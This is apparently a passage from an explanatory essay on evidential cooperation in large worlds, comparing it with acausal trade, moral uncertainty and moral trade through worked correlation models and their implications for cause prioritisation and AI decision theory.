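Christiano (2022), in *Three reasons to cooperate*, separates the two mechanisms with an example. Two civilisations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a single prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates has a 1% chance of dying and a player who defects gives the other a 2% chance of dying.

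Christiano finds two reasons to cooperate besides caring about the other player. The first, correlation, is that the players decide in similar ways. The second, reciprocity, can apply even when a player is very unlike her opponent. If he can predict her well and cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate, her choice is evidence about his prediction and so about what he will do. Christiano compares this to offering someone a toaster for a dollar, except that the offer depends on a prediction instead of a conversation.

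A player's reasons to cooperate add up. Let K be how much she values the other player's survival relative to her own. Let C be how much her cooperating raises, through similarity, the chance that the other player cooperates, and R how much it raises that chance through prediction. Under EDT, she should cooperate if K + C + R is greater than 0.5. If she doesn't care about the other player (K = 0) and C is 0.2, she should defect unless R is above 0.3.

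A commenter objected that reciprocity is just one kind of correlation. Christiano replied that "similarity" would have been a better name for the other mechanism, and that neither is a subset of the other. Oesterheld instead suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents already know that their decisions are correlated and don't need to model each other. Acausal trade could also be a special case of superrationality, since an accurate prediction is itself a source of correlation.

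An acausal trader wants to know as much as possible about her partner so that she can predict whether he will do his part, while someone practising ECL may lose her reason to cooperate if she learns too much. ECL also doesn't need the other party to have a mind, so it could apply to a rock, which nobody can trade with, even acausally. If an agent's generosity were somehow evidence that a rock would fall in a way that helped her, that would count in favour of being generous.

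But the distinction is less clear when agents think about the correlation itself. Suppose the suffering reducer knows an art lover who resembles her in every way except that he has never heard of ECL. If ECL is what persuades her to cooperate, she can no longer infer much about what he will do from the resemblance. She needs partners whose reasoning still matches hers when she takes the correlation into account. To decide whether she has any, she may have to consider how they reason about agents like her, which is close to the mutual modelling in acausal trade.

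If ECL is a form of acausal trade, that gives it a better label but adds little support to the objection that it is redundant. The moral trade that Ord describes rests on agreements, which acausal traders don't make. A reader who doubts ECL because it relies on evidence without causal influence will also have similar doubts about most acausal trade.

Acausal trade could also keep the donation ladder going. Suppose each player helps her successor only if she predicts that he will help the next person. Anyone who wants the $5 then has a reason to pass money on, even if she and her predecessor have little in common. But her predecessor has to be able to predict what she in particular will do. Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone gives much reason to cooperate unless the players can reason about each other far better than people can today. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, since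 people can often tell which of their friends will cooperate. But friends can talk and watch how the other behaves, and the suffering reducer can do neither with an art lover in a part of the universe she will never observe. Unless one of them can model the other in great detail, she has to rely on their similarity.

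## When the three reasons give different advice

People who accept ECL might still act exactly as they would have without it, and CLR comes close to conceding this. Nobody knows what most of the universe contains, but some of it is probably like the part we can see, so a person can start with the values she finds on Earth. CLR describes a "minimally viable version" of ECL as all-out ordinary cooperation with these value systems.

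Someone who had never heard of distant reasoners might follow most of CLR's practical procedure for the sake of future deals. Under that procedure, they should list the value systems people hold, ask their supporters what they most want done, avoid projects in which two camps undo each other's work, and adjust other projects to do others less harm. They should then take on whatever they are better placed to do than other cooperators. They might also spend an hour each month thinking about how to help a value system picked at random.

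Some of the steps make sense only under ECL. CLR would weight a value system partly by how many of its influential supporters take ECL seriously. It would then correct for accidents of history, such as who founded what, since they might make a view common here that is rare elsewhere. A trader doesn't need that correction because her partners are the people who actually exist. She also has no reason to spend her monthly hour on people who will never find out about it.

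ECL may also recommend more cooperation than the ordinary reasons do. CLR imagines someone whose advice influences what many other people work on. She can steer them towards her own priorities or research what would be best for all the value systems in the compromise. Ordinary prudence might lead her to be somewhat even-handed, but on CLR's account of ECL, she should be much more even-handed than that.

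### Five cases

The table takes each reason alone. The agents have only the doubts, partners and correlations listed.

| Case | Moral uncertainty | Moral trade | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of her values, no partner in reach, correlated with distant agents who want other things | Serve her own values | Serve her own values | Help the others if the benefit is large enough, given the correlation |
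| Unsure of her values, alone in a small universe | Compromise between the views she finds credible | No deal available | No reason to compromise |
| Two people, each sure of their values and correlated with nobody, who can sign a binding agreement | No reason to compromise | Sign if both gain | No reason to compromise |
| A value she thinks certainly mistaken, but common among distant agents who reason as she does | Give it no weight | Serve it only if someone who holds it can repay her | Give it weight |
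| Sure of her values, correlated only with agents who share them | Serve her own values | Make deals with any neighbours who can repay her | Serve her own values |

Only ECL gives an agent who is isolated and confident in her values a reason to help anyone else. And when nobody who holds a value she has ruled out can repay her, only ECL gives her a reason to serve that value.

Real people have some moral uncertainty and many others nearby to trade with, so they often have reason to compromise even without ECL. ECL changes what they do only when those other reasons alone would have led to a different decision. It never changes the decisions of an agent whose choices correlate only with those of agents who share her values. How close real people are to her position depends on how quickly correlation weakens as values diverge.

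### How much correlation is enough

Chi and Aldred (2024) model a million agents in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. Ten thousand of them, including you, have the same values, and the other 990,000 have values you are neutral about. Each agent can defect, producing $1 worth of what she values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth and spreading it evenly over everyone's values. Your choice makes another agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to make the same choice if she shares your values, and 0.1 percentage points more likely if she doesn't.

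If you defect, your values can expect your own dollar plus the dollars of like-minded agents who defect with you:

$1 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $21

A cooperator gives each agent's values $0.000003, so the 10,000 agents who share yours receive 3 cents' worth between them. If you cooperate, your values can expect

$0.03 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 + 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 ≈ $30

Nearly all of this, $29.70, comes from agents with other values. You should therefore cooperate, but this conclusion depends on how much influence you have on those agents. If your influence on them is b instead of 0.001, cooperating is worth about 0.63 + 29,700b dollars, which equals $21 when b is about 0.0007. You should defect if b is below that level, which is roughly a third of your influence on agents who share your values.

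The absolute size of the influences matters much less, provided the population is large. If both are divided by 100, defecting yields $1.20 and cooperating yields 33 cents, so defecting is better because your own dollar now outweighs everything else. But if there are also 100 times as many agents, in the same proportions, the totals return to $21 for defecting and $30 for cooperating. A larger universe can make up for correlations that are weak with everyone, but not for correlations that are weak only with people who want other things, because it multiplies what you lose through like-minded agents as well as what you gain from the rest.

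The threshold is about a third because cooperating produces three times as much as defecting. If it produced $10 instead of $3, an influence ratio of just under a tenth would be enough. If suffering reducers and art lovers were equally common, the suffering reducer's choice between 1 unit and 100 would need a ratio of only about a hundredth. So as the ratio falls, modest bargains stop being worthwhile before the most lopsided ones do.

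Whether an agent should cooperate also depends on how many others share her values. With the original influences, she should defect if only 500 of the million agents hold her values, since defecting brings those values $2.00 and cooperating brings $1.50. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that the model handles small groups badly. It assumes that your cooperation makes everyone else more likely to cooperate, including agents who would do better to defect. If those agents can work out that they would do better to defect, their decision is no longer much like yours, because your values differ.

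### Why correlation may follow values

The strongest current doubt about ECL concerns this ratio. DiGiovanni suspects that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, and he questions whether ECL should guide action at all, at least for humans and early AI systems and probably for advanced superintelligences too. In Chi and Aldred's model, if the influence ratio were one to ten, cooperating would be worth less than $7 and defecting would be worth $21. His objection can therefore succeed even if every agent in the universe is slightly correlated with every other.

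Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) gives a related argument. In his example, Alice wants to spend her career preventing extreme suffering and wonders whether ECL should change her plans. Buhler thinks she should assume by default that it shouldn't. A defender of ECL might reply that the agents correlated with her are a fair sample of everyone who cooperates on grounds of correlation, and that people have some clues about what that larger group values.

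Buhler rejects the fair sample, which would require that what makes two agents' decisions correlate has little to do with what gives them their values. But a shared decision theory isn't enough for correlation. The two agents must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, so that they reach the same beliefs about whether they are correlated. Human beliefs are sensitive to mood, and to who presents an argument and in what tone. Even two versions of Alice, told the same fact on different days in different ways, might reach uncorrelated conclusions.

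Agents who match Alice closely enough to meet these demanding conditions are likely to have developed from a similar starting point, which would tend to give them similar values as well. Buhler draws an analogy with biology. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the most likely explanation is common ancestry, because unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features but rarely match so closely.

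Some of the agents correlated with Alice may still want other things. Buhler replies that these agents came to be correlated with her in one of a few specific ways, and there is no reason to expect their values to be representative of the universe's. To find out what they want, she would need simulations accurate enough to track tiny differences in people's histories, and the effort would probably outweigh any gain. If she acts on a rough guess, she is more likely to give something up for nothing than to benefit from a trade. So these agents either roughly share her values or have values she can't predict, and she should carry on as before.

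CLR's minimal version of ECL is vulnerable to this argument because it treats the values on Earth as a guide to those of distant partners. An Earth-like planet may well have people with a mix of views like ours, but the people there whose decisions match Alice's may hold a different mix.

The fragility of correlation matters less than Buhler suggests, however. For simplicity, he treats two agents as either correlated or not. If correlation comes in degrees, fragility lowers Alice's influence on everyone, which by itself doesn't change her decision in a large enough universe. Only the argument from common origins implies a lower ratio. Buhler also allows that an enormous number of agents might make the gains large even if very few of Alice's counterparts have different values. In Chi and Aldred's model, this concedes too much, because the sacrifices made by her like-minded counterparts grow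 at the same rate as the gains.

Buhler may no longer hold all of these views, and he thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better. DiGiovanni has since written that his scepticism "basically holds up", though he considers other topics more important.

If they are right, ECL still has its own justification but rarely changes a decision. Alice would have an evidential reason to do what her distant counterparts would want, but they would want either what she already wanted or something she couldn't identify.

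### The case for a higher ratio

Finnveden considers arguments on both sides in *Implications of ECL*. The reasoning for ECL is almost the same whether someone mainly wants to create good things or to prevent suffering, so a person's response to it should be about equally good evidence of how either group responds. But she has probably already seen how other people react to such arguments, so her own choice adds little evidence about people in general. It may mostly be evidence about agents who are especially similar to her, and having the same values may be part of that similarity.

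Finnveden is uncertain but guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He infers that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. At exactly 10%, cooperation in Chi and Aldred's model would have to produce about $9.60, rather than $3, for every dollar an agent gives up. That would rule out many compromises without making ECL irrelevant. But the 10% figure is an intuition about other humans, and he expects weaker correlations with aliens and still weaker ones with many AI systems.

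Chi and Aldred call the ratio highly contested and take no joint position on it, but Chi thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. They expect some convergence in how agents reason, either because there is one correct way to reason or because successful agents tend to settle on methods that work. This convergence would make agents of very different origins more likely to reason alike, which Buhler's comparison with animals puts in doubt. But agents who converge on good methods in general might still differ on whether to cooperate.

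They also propose that agents make one general commitment to cooperate. In their example, agent A can keep $1 or clap her hands to give B $4. B can keep $1 or whirr an antenna to give C $5, and C can keep $2 or stamp a wheel to give A $7. Their options differ, but all three can see the choice as keeping or giving. If they know that they reason alike, A should expect C to give if she gives, so she should clap. Agents across the universe could likewise all face the same choice of whether to commit to benefiting others who practise ECL, even if they would carry out the commitment in completely different ways.

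This is a good answer to the worry that distant agents have different actions available, but a weaker answer to DiGiovanni, because people's values may affect whether they make the commitment at all. CLR lists several ways this could happen. For instance, people whose aims conflict with those of the people around them may think about cooperation more often, and some values are easier for others to serve. CLR thinks such differences complicate ECL but don't defeat it, provided agents think about the decision abstractly enough.

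To act on the commitment, Alice also needs to know what her partners want. Chi and Aldred suggest relying on broad guesses, such as that agents who practise ECL usually want more resources and more opportunities to trade. Buhler's doubts about predicting particular values apply less to guesses this general. But such guesses justify only general forms of help, many of which people already have other reasons to provide.

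### What would change in practice

Of the ways to help, Chi and Aldred most emphasise building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so that it cooperates with other value systems. They want this whether or not the AI shares human values. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* compares giving a random civilisation's values 1 unit of benefit with giving our own values x units. Without ECL, we should help ourselves only if x is greater than f, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much we already care about what the other civilisation wants. ECL raises this threshold.

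Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to improve how misaligned AI would treat alien civilisations. Misaligned AI here means AI whose values differ greatly from what its makers intended. The multiplier is limited partly because he thinks we would care a little about alien values even without ECL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is 0.2 and ECL doubles the value of helping. Then ECL changes the decision only when x is between 0.2 and 0.4. Below 0.2 we should help the aliens even without ECL, and above 0.4 we should still help ourselves.

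Moral uncertainty could account for part of f, since someone who might be wrong about what matters has reason to want future AI to leave room for other views. Ordinary trade is also a reason to want AI that is good at reaching agreements with the people and other AI systems it meets. Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal for work by Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Emery Cooper, cites better causal cooperation as one benefit of improving how AI systems reason about decisions. It gives the everyday example of a language model checking whether it would be bad if every copy of it gave its users the same recommendation.

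But the proposal also aims to prevent AI systems from drifting towards CDT by accident. Most multi-agent reinforcement learning produces behaviour like CDT's, according to the proposal, and a system that follows CDT would want its successors to follow it too. Someone motivated only by moral uncertainty has little reason to care which decision theory an AI uses. A trader has some reason to care, since CDT can hinder deals that nobody can enforce, but she has no reason to want the AI to cooperate with civilisations it will never meet.

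Finnveden's other suggestions are mostly modest. People who want to spread a particular vision of the far future should mind a little less if a rival vision wins. Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less important, because aliens might use some of the space that humans would have settled, but he doubts its importance falls by as much as half. He doesn't think ECL has much bearing on rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, since he doesn't see these mainly as contests between visions of the universe.

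His treatment of suffering could make a larger difference. Suppose ten times as many agents share your concern about suffering as share your idea of a good future, but are on average half as correlated with you. ECL would then make work against suffering five times as valuable. Moral uncertainty gives no such multiplier, because ten times as many supporters don't make a view ten times as likely to be true. Nor does moral trade, unless those supporters can offer something in return.

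The reasons also differ in what they imply a person should find out. Someone unsure of her values has good reason to learn what thoughtful strangers decided and why, but someone who relies on ECL can lose her reason to cooperate by learning it. Finnveden therefore suggests that it might be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until the systems and their builders understand the subjects better.
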